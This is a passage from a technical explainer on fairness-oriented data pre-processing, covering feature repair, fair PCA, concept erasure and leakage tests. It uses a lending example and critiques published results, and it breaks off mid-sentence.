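The common distribution takes the median of the groups' values at each rank. With two groups, this can be the midpoint. Suppose a quarter of group A earns more than 60,000 and a quarter of group B earns more than 40,000. Someone in group A who earns 60,000 and someone in group B who earns 40,000 then both get a repaired income of 50,000. Incomes keep their order within each group, so the lender can still prefer higher earners within a group, but a repaired income alone no longer indicates the group.

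A data holder can also choose to repair the data only partially. *TabFairGAN* (2021), a paper on generating fair synthetic data, gives the formula for partial repair, in which a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how far each value moves towards the common distribution. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the two incomes would become 55,000 and 45,000.

The formula repairs one column at a time, so it can leave differences between groups in how the columns relate to each other. Suppose people in group A with high incomes tend to have long credit histories, while those in group B tend to have short ones. Repair gives each column the same distribution in both groups, but it preserves everyone's rank within their group, so these opposite patterns remain. A model that sees both columns can still use them to infer the group. Hort and colleagues describe later methods that use conditional models to repair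 several columns.

The *correlation remover*, available in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, is simpler. It predicts each feature from the sensitive attribute with a linear regression and subtracts the part that the attribute explains. With two groups, this means shifting each group's values until both groups have the overall average:

$$x' = x - (\bar{x}_{\text{group}} - \bar{x})$$

In the earlier example, where average income was 2 units higher in A than in B, the lender would subtract 0.8 from every income in A and add 1.2 to every income in B. If the two groups' income distributions have the same spread and shape, the adjusted distributions are indistinguishable.

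Removing the correlation does not remove other differences between the groups. In the other example, the groups had the same average income, but the variance was 4 in A and 1 in B. The correlation was already zero, so the method changes nothing. If incomes are normally distributed, a lender that accepts everyone earning at least 2 units above the average would accept 16% of A and 2% of B.

Like the disparate impact remover, the correlation remover needs to know each new applicant's group. Kamiran and Calders thought it contradictory to use the sensitive attribute in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it, and they warned of legal liability. A lender that repairs only its training data avoids this problem, but new applicants' data still contain the original differences between groups. Projections that remove group information can also avoid this problem, because they apply the same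 formula to everyone.

*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a related method, which randomly alters one group's features before they reach a fixed model. The method also requires the sensitive attribute. Randomness is awkward in lending, as the paper notes, because a rejected applicant could apply again and hope for a better draw.

### What independence guarantees

Feature repair aims at a strong guarantee. Let $Z$ stand for everything the model sees about an applicant. If $Z$ is independent of the group $G$, meaning that it has exactly the same distribution in both groups, then for any decision rule $f$

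$$P(f(Z)=1 \mid G=A) = P(f(Z)=1 \mid G=B)$$

Every rule built on such features satisfies demographic parity, however complicated the rule is and whatever its developer wanted to predict. This is because the rule picks out some set of values of $Z$, and every set of values is equally common in both groups.

The guarantee requires all the features together to be independent of group membership. It covers only models that use just these features, so it no longer applies if a developer adds the original postcode. The independence must also hold among the people who apply. If the lender opens branches in new towns and its applicants' incomes change, a repair based on past records may no longer make the groups match.

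Approximate independence still gives an approximate guarantee. Any lending rule can be used as a crude detector of group membership, by labelling accepted applicants as members of A and refused ones as members of B. The acceptance gap therefore can't be larger than the gap the best possible detector achieves between the share of A and the share of B that it labels as A. If that detector labels 55% of A and 45% of B as members of A, no lending rule that uses the same features can have an acceptance gap of more than 10 percentage points. A detector trained in practice gives less assurance, because a better one may exist.

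Independence does not guarantee equalized odds. Under demographic parity, the lender does best by accepting everyone who repaid in both groups, plus 120 defaulters in B. The true positive rate is then 100% in both groups, but the false positive rate is zero in A and 43% in B. Because the base rates differ, only a model whose predictions are unrelated to repayment could satisfy both criteria.

### Rewriting whole records

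Full independence may remove too much. A lender may think it acceptable to use income in its decisions, even though income differs between groups, but want to block the influence of postcode. *Justifiable fairness*, a criterion for this case, allows the sensitive attribute to influence decisions only through attributes that someone has declared *admissible*.

*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) presents a method that rewrites a dataset to meet this criterion. The paper uses the example of hiring records for manual labour in which employers preferred men regardless of physical strength. A method that only enforces the required statistical independence may change the records so that all the men are strong and all the women weak. CausalPre is designed to keep the realistic variation in strength and change the hiring outcomes instead.

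The user first labels each column as sensitive, inadmissible, admissible or neutral. CausalPre measures how strongly each pair of columns is related and arranges the columns in small overlapping sets, because estimating how all the columns vary together would take too much computation. It treats the outcome separately, linking it only to the admissible and neutral columns that predict it best. It then generates a new dataset from these estimated relationships, one set of columns at a time. In the lender's new records, repayment would depend on income but no longer directly on group or postcode.

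Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on three real datasets, training models on the rewritten data and testing them on the original. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive prediction between people who had the same admissible attributes but belonged to different groups. On Census-KDD, which has 196,130 records and 28 columns, CausalPre cut discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for a neural network. The AUC for predicting the outcome fell by less than 0.7%, and the rewriting took under two minutes. No competing method consistently both discriminated less than a model trained on the original data and predicted better than one trained without the sensitive and inadmissible columns.

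These percentages are not reductions in the demographic parity gap. If income is admissible and lower in group B, a model can meet the criterion perfectly while accepting far fewer people from B. The result depends heavily on who decides which columns are admissible.

That decision is often hard. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, a later paper by the same researchers (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026), gives the example of a postcode that correlates with race but also shows that the applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. Declaring postcode inadmissible discards this legitimate information. In other cases the legitimate factor is missing from the data. For example, a low-income student's high test score may indicate resilience, which nobody recorded.

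LatentPre adds a hidden attribute to represent such factors. It assumes that this attribute affects both the outcome and some of the inadmissible columns, and is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The method estimates how likely each value of the hidden attribute is for each record, uses these estimates to update the relationships between columns, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing noticeably.

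To test LatentPre, Zheng and colleagues reclassified some useful columns as inadmissible, one each in Adult and COMPAS and six in Census-KDD. LatentPre cut discrimination by 80%, 46% and 77% respectively, while AUC fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2%. When they deleted useful columns instead, it cut discrimination by 75%, 50% and 83%, while AUC fell by 0.4%, 0.3% and 2.6%. They suggest that the results on COMPAS were weaker because the dataset is small and its useful information is closely tied to the sensitive attributes. The method's main assumption is harder to check outside such experiments. For instance, local economic decline may well be related to race, in which case a hidden attribute unrelated to race can capture only part of it.

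### The case for pre-processing, reason by reason

Advocates of pre-processing argue first that it works with any later model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, list this as its main advantage, but add that it may reduce accuracy unpredictably and leave unfairness in the test data. Developers can train any model on the cleaned data, but the gain in fairness carries over to every model only if the features are independent of the group when the model makes its decisions. Most of the methods described here do not achieve that independence.

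For the other methods, the effect depends on the model. CausalPre's guarantee assumes a "reasonable" classifier, one whose predictions closely follow the data it learned from. Even so, its reduction in discrimination on Census-KDD ranged from 59% to 77% across models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this variation to stronger models picking up subtler correlations. Kamiran and Calders found that relabelling carried over better to decision trees, which are sensitive to small changes in the data, than to more stable models. Evolved weights are not model-independent, because the search tailors them to one type of model.

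A second argument is that one cleaned dataset can serve many users. Zheng and colleagues call this a "once-for-all" benefit and point out that the users need no expertise in fairness. It applies best to repaired features, which do not depend on the outcome a user wants to predict. Weights and new labels are specific to one outcome. The lender's weights, for example, balance repayment between the groups and would not necessarily help a user who wanted to predict late payments. Relabelled data could even mislead someone who took the labels as facts, for example when estimating how much money the lender lost to defaulters in group A.

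Another claimed advantage is that a data holder can act without controlling the modelling. Li and colleagues note that the holder needs technical and legal permission to change the data. The holder also needs the sensitive attribute, though it may not have to pass this on. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, list better compliance with privacy rules as an advantage. Reweighing can undermine this, because anyone who receives the lender's weights and labels can work out everyone's group. For example, a repayer with a weight of 1.6 must come from B.

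A data holder that does no modelling also can't easily tell whether its changes worked. Oldfield and colleagues built a benchmark, FairPrep, that measures fairness both in the processed data and in models trained on them. They compared reweighing, the disparate impact remover, learned fair representations and optimised pre-processing. The third recodes each person as a mixture of typical cases. The fourth randomly changes features and labels to reduce discrimination while limiting how much each record can change. The table gives the difference between groups in the share of positive labels, in percentage points, before anyone trains a model.

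| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Learned fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Optimised pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS | 13.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| German credit | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The disparate impact remover changes only features and the measure uses only labels, so these figures can't support Oldfield and colleagues' conclusion that the remover has little effect on its own. The zeros for reweighing are also uninformative, because the formula is designed to produce them. Learned fair representations reached their small differences by distorting the labels. All 1,000 people in the German credit data became positive cases, and in COMPAS the number of positive cases fell from 2,795 to 161.

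Seeing the effect on decisions requires training a model. Oldfield and colleagues report testing reweighing with logistic regression on the Adult data, at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. With reweighing, most of the fairness measures stayed closer to their ideal values, and balanced accuracy was about the same. A data holder could run trials like this before releasing its data, but it would then have to do some modelling itself.

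The last argument is that pre-processing treats bias at its source. This is convincing when the bias comes from the data and the data holder knows its cause. If loan officers recorded borrowers from B as defaulters too readily, correcting those records is better than compensating for them later. The argument is weaker for equalizing base rates, because a difference in base rates may come from biased records or from real differences in repayment, and the formulas for relabelling and reweighing treat both the same way. Yu and colleagues, who assume that their labels are correct, refuse to change any values for fear of misleading the model. Li and colleagues add that the design, training and evaluation of a model can introduce bias that was never in the data. Reweighing and relabelling also cannot supply the missing repayment records of people the lender turned away.

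## Reducing dimensions to remove group information

The feature repairs described so far work only if the lender knows each new applicant's group. The lender can avoid this requirement by deriving one recoding of the features from past records and applying it to everyone. The recoding should make the groups hard to tell apart while losing as little other information as possible.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, treated these as two competing goals. Their method, which recodes each applicant as a mixture of typical cases, gives the applicant a probability of belonging to each case. On average, each case $k$ should be equally common in both groups:

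$$P(k \mid G=A) = P(k \mid G=B)$$

This condition concerns averages, so it can hold even when the recoding reveals each person's group. Suppose there are two typical cases. Everyone in group A has a 50% probability of belonging to each, while half of group B belongs entirely to the first and the other half entirely to the second. The average probability for each case is 50% in both groups, but a model given the individual probabilities can identify everyone's group. Linear projections have the same weakness.

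### How well is the group hidden?

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, proposed a definition based on detectors, which are rules that try to guess a person's group from the reduced features $z$. The user first chooses a family of detectors, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The projection is fair up to $\Delta$ for that family if every detector $h$ in it satisfies

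$$\big|P(h(z)=1 \mid G=A) - P(h(z)=1 \mid G=B)\big| \le \Delta$$

Any lending rule from the same family then also has an acceptance gap of at most $\Delta$, but the bound does not cover rules outside the family. A lender that checks only linear detectors and later trains a neural network has no guarantee about the network.

The lender also has to estimate $\Delta$ from a limited number of records. Olfat and Aswani prove that with probability at least $1-e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, the true value exceeds the measured one by no more than

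$$8\sqrt{V/n} + \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $V$ measures how flexible the family is. For linear rules on $d$ reduced features, $V$ is $d+1$. With five features, 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 70 percentage points, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. With 100,000 records it is 7 points. The real error is usually much smaller than such worst-case bounds, but a small lender can't prove that its projection hides the group.

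To meet their definition for linear rules, Olfat and Aswani limit the differences between the groups' projected means and covariances, which describe how much the features vary and how they vary together. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) found that solving the resulting optimization problem took more than 2,000 seconds on artificial data with 100 columns. Their simpler method took less than half a second with 800 columns.

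### Fair PCA, step by step

Ideally, no function of the reduced features would reveal anything about the group. Kleindessner and colleagues relax this demand in two ways. They consider only linear functions, and they require these to be uncorrelated with the group instead of independent of it. The problem then has an exact solution that takes four steps:

1. Set $g_i = 1$ for each person in group A and $g_i = 0$ for each person in B, and subtract the average $\bar g$.
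2. Multiply each person's features by the result and add everything up: $c = \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)\,x_i$. This gives one number per feature, proportional to that feature's covariance with the group.
3. Find all the directions perpendicular to $c$, which form its *null space*. With $d$ features there are $d-1$ independent ones. Put a set of perpendicular directions of length one into the columns of a matrix $R$.
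4. Run ordinary PCA on the data within that space, $R^\top x_i$. If $\Lambda$ holds the $k$ directions with the most variance, the fair projection is $U = R\Lambda$.

The vector $c$ turns out to be a multiple of the difference between the groups' average records. If $p$ is the share of people in A, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages,

$$c = n\,p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Every column of $U$ is perpendicular to $c$, so $U^\top\mu_A = U^\top\mu_B$, and the groups have the same average after projection. If the features are normally distributed in each group with the same covariances, the groups differed only in their averages, so the reduced features are independent of the group. Any model trained on them satisfies demographic parity.

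The lender uses the group labels only to find $U$, so it can compute $z = U^\top x$ for new applicants without them.

With more than two groups, the method removes one direction for each group after the first. A lender with 50 columns of data and four ethnic groups can keep up to 47 dimensions, or 46 if it also wants to hide each person's sex.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size differ only in their averages. Group A's average is 3 units higher on feature 1 and 4 units higher on feature 2. Within each group, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The lender wants to keep one number per applicant.

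The averages lie 5 units apart, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Across all applicants, the variance in that direction is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 5^2 = 7.25$$

and in the perpendicular direction it is 1. Ordinary PCA therefore keeps $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which has 88% of the total variance. It is also the best possible number for identifying the group. If the features are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 99.4% of applicants correctly.

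Fair PCA has only the perpendicular direction left, so it keeps

$$z = 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$$

The difference between the groups' average $z$ values is now $0.8\times3 - 0.6\times4 = 0$. Without using group membership, the formula gives a $z$ of 5 to both an applicant from A with features (13, 9) and one from B with features (10, 5), because each is equally far above or below their own group's average.

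This projection keeps 12% of the total variance, but most of what it discards is the difference between the groups, which it was meant to remove. A better measure of the loss is the share of the variation *within* each group that $z$ still explains, which is 64% for feature 1 and 36% for feature 2. The lender has lost about a third of the useful variation if repayment depends on feature 1, and all of it if repayment depends on $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$.

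The correlation remover would have kept all of this within-group variation, because it uses each person's group label. The projection has to treat a high value of $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ the same way whether it comes from belonging to A or from being an unusually strong applicant in B, so it removes both.

### Partial removal and equal opportunity

A lender may not want to remove everything. Kleindessner and colleagues add a dial by giving the model both the fair projection and a shrunken copy of the ordinary one:

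$$\big(U_{\text{fair}}^\top x,\;\; \lambda\, U_{\text{PCA}}^\top x\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model receives only the fair features. At $\lambda = 1$ it also receives everything that ordinary PCA would have provided. Values in between preserve all the group information, but many training methods discourage the model from relying on it because they penalize large squared weights. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a model needs a weight 100 times larger than at $\lambda = 1$ to use the ordinary features as strongly, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger.

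Adjusting $\lambda$ therefore limits the use of group information only if the later model has such a penalty. A decision tree splits on the order of values, which shrinking does not change, so any $\lambda$ above zero leaves that information fully available to the tree. Rescaling every column to the same variance, a routine step, also undoes the shrinking. This makes relying on $\lambda$ risky for a data holder who passes the features on to others.

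For equal opportunity, the lender runs the same four steps on repayers only, the 360 in group A and the 120 in group B. After projection, the two groups' repayers have the same averages, while the defaulters' averages may still differ. The projection now depends on the recorded outcome, so it is suited only to that prediction task, and any errors in the labels affect it. *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to equalized odds by finding the directions that reveal the group among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative outcomes, and removing both sets.

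### Linear concept erasure

Language-model researchers developed very similar tools, called *concept erasure*, to remove a concept such as gender from the internal numbers a network uses to represent a text. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main linear methods. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the data onto the null space of the classifier's weights, and repeats until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept. RLACE trains the projection and the classifier against each other. LEACE removes all covariance with the concept while changing the data as little as possible.

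These methods overlap with fair PCA. Kleindessner and colleagues show that SAL, another erasure method, produces the same subspace as fair PCA when fair PCA keeps $d-1$ dimensions. Fair PCA can also keep fewer dimensions.

Erasing a concept often removes other useful information too. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates how much is lost in the case of two directions. If the direction to keep and the direction to remove have a cosine of $\rho$, a perpendicular projection leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the first one's squared length. In the worked example, the cosine is 0.6 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2, so the projection leaves 64% and 36%. A slanted projection can preserve the wanted direction exactly, but it must amplify some other input by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 times for feature 1 and 1.67 times for feature 2. If the two directions coincide, no linear map can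 keep one and remove the other.

The SPLINCE method uses this freedom. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) formulates it as mapping the data's covariance with the concept to zero while leaving its covariance with the task unchanged. This is useful when the features feed into a model that is already trained, but less so when the lender trains a new one, because any two linear maps that remove exactly the same direction keep the same information. In the worked example, a slanted projection that preserves feature 1 gives $x_1 - 0.75x_2$, which is 1.25 times the $z$ from fair PCA.

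### Leakage

*Leakage* is information about the group that a model can still recover from supposedly cleaned data. It can remain even when the groups have equal averages. Suppose that after projection both groups have a normal distribution with an average of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in A and 3 in B. A linear model trained to predict the group does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. But a rule that assigns everyone within 1.57 units of zero to A and everyone else to B correctly identifies 88% of A and 60% of B, or 74% of people when the groups are of equal size.

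A lender that accepted everyone within 1.57 units of zero would accept 88% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 48 points. Most lenders would not use such an odd rule, but an ordinary cut-off also produces a gap when one group varies more than the other, as in the correlation remover example.

Leakage is sometimes visible in images. Kleindessner and colleagues applied fair PCA to 202,599 photographs of celebrities. To hide who wore glasses, the method added something like glasses to every face, which made the original wearers hard to pick out. It also worked for beards and moustaches, but it failed for hats and baldness, perhaps because hats and hair vary too much for one average difference to describe them.

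A test for leakage should use several kinds of detector. The lender computes the projection on one part of its records, trains linear and nonlinear detectors to predict the group from the reduced features, and tests them on records used in neither step. It should run the same detectors on the original features, since an AUC of 0.65 is a large improvement from 0.95 but almost none from 0.66. Even if every detector fails, a stronger one may succeed. Kleindessner and colleagues note that this has happened even to elaborate neural methods whose training included a detector.

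### Stronger ways to hide the group

One remedy is to match the groups' covariances as well as their averages. Kleindessner and colleagues do this approximately by keeping, after step 3, only the directions in which the groups' covariances differ least, and running PCA within those. No projection can match the covariances exactly if one group varies more than the other in every direction, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3.

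Groups with equal averages and covariances may still differ. For instance, everyone in A might score either 1 or −1, in equal numbers, while B has a normal distribution with the same average and variance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, therefore compare whole distributions. They use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which starts from a measure of similarity between two records that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 with distance:

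$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The squared MMD adds the average similarity between members of A to the average similarity between members of B, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a member of A and a member of B. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 3, with $\sigma = 1$, it is

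$$0.577 + 0.229 - 2\times 0.302 = 0.20$$

so it picks up the difference that the averages miss. Lee and colleagues look for the projection that keeps the most variance while bringing the MMD close to zero. Their search can only promise a solution that no small change would improve. With 800 columns it took about 43 seconds in the timings by Kleindessner and colleagues.

*Kernel* methods are another remedy. They describe each person by similarities to the people in the training data, so a linear function of these similarities can be a curved function of the original features. Applying fair PCA to the similarities therefore prevents some nonlinear models from detecting the group. The computation grows with the cube of the number of records, which was too much for a dataset of 40,000 records. The lender also has to keep its training records to score anyone new.

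Kleindessner and colleagues compared these remedies on 2,261 people from the Adult data, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table shows results for ten dimensions. The linear model separates the two classes with a flat boundary, while the kernel model can use a curved one. A model that predicted $50,000 or less for everyone would be 75.1% accurate and have no gap.

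| Projection | Linear model: accuracy | Linear model: parity gap | Kernel model: accuracy | Kernel model: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7% | 18 points | 93.6% | 16 points |
| Fair PCA | 81.3% | 4 points | 93.4% | 16 points |
| Fair PCA with covariances matched closely | 75.1% | 0 points | 86.9% | 9 points |
| Lee and colleagues, strict setting | 75.1% | 0 points | 83.6% | 5 points |
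| Fair kernel PCA | 78.3% | 2 points | 79.9% | 4 points |

For the linear model, fair PCA offers a good trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It removes most of the gap and keeps about four fifths of the accuracy gained over predicting a low income for everyone. Matching covariances, the strict version of MMD, INLP and, again, several variants with only two dimensions all produced zero gap, but their accuracy was 75.1%, exactly that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. Such a model is useless, even though it shows no gap between groups.

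The kernel model's results, in which fair PCA seems to achieve nothing, probably exaggerate the leakage. Its accuracy of 93% is well above what models usually reach on new people in the Adult data, and it scored 99.9% on the German credit data, so it had probably memorized many of the records it was scored on. A model that reproduces the recorded outcomes also reproduces the groups' different base rates. With only two dimensions, where memorizing is harder, some group information still leaked, but far less: fair PCA cut the gap from 20 to 6 points for the kernel model and from 20 to 2 for the linear model.

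*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a projection trained to make the groups' distributions match, and reports that group membership became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions. Other recent methods change the data nonlinearly. *MANCE* (2026) describes one, Obliviator, which repeatedly removes the directions in a nonlinear feature space that best predict group membership. *MANCE* also proposes restricting any such method to changes that keep the data realistic, so that less unrelated information is lost.

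### What no representation can do

Sometimes no linear projection can hide the group, whichever method is used. Kleindessner and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one group has the same two feature values, at the centre of a circle, and the other group is spread evenly around the circle. Projecting the data onto any line puts the first group at a single point and nearly everyone else at other points.

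Nonlinear methods are more flexible, but a difference in base rates still limits them. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) calls a representation *sufficient* if it keeps everything the features reveal about the outcome, and points out that this generally conflicts with hiding the group when outcome and group are related. In the lender's data, 60% of A and 30% of B repaid. If the features account for that difference, a correct score must average 60% in A and 30% in B. But any score computed from a representation that is independent of the group has the same average in both, so such a representation has lost something that helps to predict repayment. The paper's method trains a neural network to increase the representation's dependence on the outcome and reduce its dependence on the group, and the user sets the balance with a number between 0 and 1.

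*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies the same problem when the later task is unknown and the aim is to keep as much information as possible. It derives the conditions on the data under which perfect erasure is possible, and notes that general erasure methods often lose much useful information.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that a designer cannot guarantee that a representation will be fair in later use without access to the data on which its fairness will be judged. For criteria that depend on true outcomes, such as equalized odds, the designer also needs those outcomes. Suppose a representation contains only the values "high" and "low", each assigned to half of each group, and a lender accepts everyone with "high". The acceptance rates are equal, but if all the repayers in A are "high" and all the repayers in B are "low", the true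 positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B. The rates might be equal for another outcome, so the representation alone cannot guarantee equalized odds.

*Fair Representation* (2021) offers a more optimistic result. It shows that a representation can fully satisfy seven group criteria when they don't conflict, which requires equal base rates. Otherwise, it can still limit how badly each one fails. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which applies to designers who lack the relevant data.

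### Keeping what predicts the outcome

PCA chooses directions by their variance, and a direction can vary a lot without helping to predict repayment. *Sufficient dimension reduction* chooses by relevance instead. It looks for a few weighted sums of the features that contain everything the features reveal about a target. If the columns of $B$ hold the weights, the outcome $Y$ must be independent of the features $X$ once these sums are known:

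$$Y \perp X \mid B^\top X$$

The target can also be the group, in which case the method finds the directions that reveal it. In 2019, Tan and colleagues removed these directions and trained models on the rest.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, apply it to the outcome and the group together. Some directions may help to predict repayment but reveal nothing about the group, and these are safe to keep. Others do both, and each of these involves a choice between accuracy and fairness. Their method, Sequential Fair Projection, makes these choices one at a time:

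1. Estimate the directions that predict the outcome, those that reveal the group, and those that do both. Rank the shared ones by how strongly they relate to outcome and group together.
2. Remove every group-revealing direction from the features and find what still predicts the outcome in the remainder. Train a model on that.
3. Add back the strongest shared direction and train again. Repeat until all the shared directions are back, recording accuracy and unfairness each time.
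4. Among the models that reach at least 95% of the accuracy of a model trained on all the features, choose the least unfair.

Shi and colleagues prove that the best achievable squared error never rises as removed directions are added back. In simulations with ten features and six shared directions, each addition lowered the errors but widened the difference between the groups' errors. A lender can therefore see how much each direction widens that difference, which a single penalty weight would not show.

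They also state that predictions from step 2 are independent of the group, but this requires an assumption about the features that real data rarely satisfy. Suppose that only postcode directly reveals the group, but income is correlated with postcode. Removing the postcode direction leaves income, which still partly predicts the group. This problem is mostly absent in the simulations because the features start out uncorrelated. Tan and colleagues handle it better by requiring the kept directions to be uncorrelated with the removed ones, but they get full independence only if the projected features and the sensitive attribute are jointly normal. A lender should test the result of step 2 for leakage before relying on it.

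### How much usefulness is left

Shi and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, Adult and Bank, with gender as the sensitive attribute in Adult and age (under or over 25) in Bank. Bank is a Portuguese dataset for predicting whether a client will open a deposit. Their parity gap compares the groups' average predicted scores, not the shares of people accepted. They also report the largest gap between the groups' acceptance rates that any score threshold could produce. The last row of the table shows a model that predicts "no" for everyone, with figures based on the class shares that Kleindessner and colleagues give for the two datasets.

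| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap in average scores | Adult: largest gap at any threshold | Bank: accuracy | Bank: gap in average scores | Bank: largest gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.90% | 17.37 | 35.12 | 91.17% | 6.72 | 26.28 |
| Sequential Fair Projection | 76.88% | 3.78 | 10.52 | 89.66% | 0.51 | 10.57 |
| RLACE | 72.79% | 5.24 | 7.45 | 72.51% | 1.02 | 8.98 |
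| INLP | 68.27% | 4.16 | 8.58 | 70.13% | 0.93 | 10.44 |
| Always "no" | 76.1% | 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 0 | 0 |

On Bank, the gap in average scores nearly disappears, but a lender could still have an acceptance gap of more than 10 points, depending on the threshold it chose. Score distributions can differ even when their averages match, as in the leakage example.

On Adult, logistic regression is 8.8 points more accurate than always predicting "no" (the last row), while Sequential Fair Projection is only 0.8 points more accurate, so it keeps about 9% of the improvement. This percentage depends on the share of low earners, which varies a little between versions of the dataset. With the smaller sample's share of 75.1%, it would be 18%. On Bank, the fair model keeps 1.0 of 2.5 points, or about 39%, so the 1.5-point drop in accuracy is most of the improvement over always predicting "no".

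On both datasets, RLACE, INLP and nearly all the other methods in the comparison are less accurate than a model that always predicts "no". On Bank, the four methods that change the training procedure have accuracies between 59% and 61%. Beating these methods is weak evidence for Sequential Fair Projection, since the model that always predicts "no" would also beat them, with no gap between groups.

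These models may be more useful than their accuracy suggests. When most people belong to one class, a model can rank people well and still be barely more accurate than always predicting that class. Shi and colleagues measured usefulness only by accuracy, so their results don't show whether these models rank people well.

The selection rule in step 4 has the same weakness. On Adult it requires 80.7% accuracy, which the reported model misses by almost 4 points, so the experiment must not have followed the rule. On Bank it requires 86.6%, and a model that always predicts "no" passes with 88.7% and a gap of zero. Applied as written, the rule would select that model over every other. A lender could instead require the fair model to keep some minimum share of the improvement over always predicting the majority class, or measure usefulness by the AUC for predicting repayment, which is 0.5 for any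 model that gives everyone the same score.

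## Reducing dimensions so that every group is represented equally well

Error-equalizing fair PCA is meant to stop a projection from discarding the details that distinguish one group's members from one another. Ordinary PCA is most likely to discard these details when a group is small or its features vary little, because the group then adds little to the total error that PCA minimizes.

### Men's and women's faces

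*The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs used to study face recognition. Each picture has 42 × 42 pixels, so a face is a record of 1,764 numbers. After PCA, the average reconstruction error was higher for women's faces than for men's. With 20 dimensions, the gap was up to 10% of the total error.

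The collection has 10,270 pictures of men and 2,962 of women, so PCA might have fitted the larger group. To check this, Samadi and colleagues drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear. The average error was still higher for women.

This result could arise because PCA's directions suit men's faces, or because the women's pictures vary in more ways, in which case any 20 numbers would describe them less well. Comparing the two groups' errors cannot show which explanation is right.

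### Which error to equalize

The reconstruction error of group $g$ is the average squared difference between its members' records and their reconstructions:

$$\mathrm{error}_g(U) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \lVert x_i - UU^\top x_i \rVert^2$$

The *excess error* subtracts the smallest error that the group could have with the same number of dimensions, if the projection served that group alone:

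$$\mathrm{excess}_g(U) = \mathrm{error}_g(U) - \min_V\, \mathrm{error}_g(V)$$

Excess error measures what a group loses by sharing a projection with others. On the face data, ordinary PCA gave women a much higher excess error than men, so its choice of directions favoured men. However, Samadi and colleagues appear to have measured this on the full collection rather than the balanced samples.

They chose excess error because equalizing the plain error can hurt one group without helping the other. Suppose the data are two-dimensional, and group A has a variance of 1 in every direction, while group B varies only along axis 1, with a variance of 4. Projecting onto any single direction loses a variance of 1 in A. Projecting onto axis 1 loses nothing in B, so axis 1 is the best choice for both groups and both excess errors are zero. The plain errors are 1 for A and 0 for B. To equalize the plain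 errors, the lender would have to turn the direction by 30 degrees, which would raise B's error to 1 and leave A's unchanged.

Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, nevertheless equalize the plain errors. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are those of the better-served and worse-served group, their method runs ordinary PCA on

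$$\alpha C + (1-\alpha)(C_B - C_A)$$

and searches for the value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest gap. (Their printed formula has $C_A - C_B$, which would favour the group that is already better served.) They warn that the gap may close because both groups' errors rise, so a second version of the method forbids any error above the worse-served group's original one. That limit would still permit the 30-degree turn in the example, since neither error exceeds 1.

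Plain error is arguably worth looking at too, because a model trained on the reduced data cannot use anything the projection discarded, whether or not another projection could have kept it. In the example, the excess errors are zero, but half of A's variation is gone. Changing the direction cannot help A, so the lender would have to keep a second dimension.

### Two dimensions reduced to one

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into two equally large groups with the same average income and the same average length of credit history. Applicants in group A differ only in income, with a variance of 4, and those in group B differ only in length of credit history, with a variance of 1. The lender wants to keep one number per applicant.

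Either group alone would fit into one dimension without error, so here the excess error equals the plain error. If the chosen direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the income axis, the errors are

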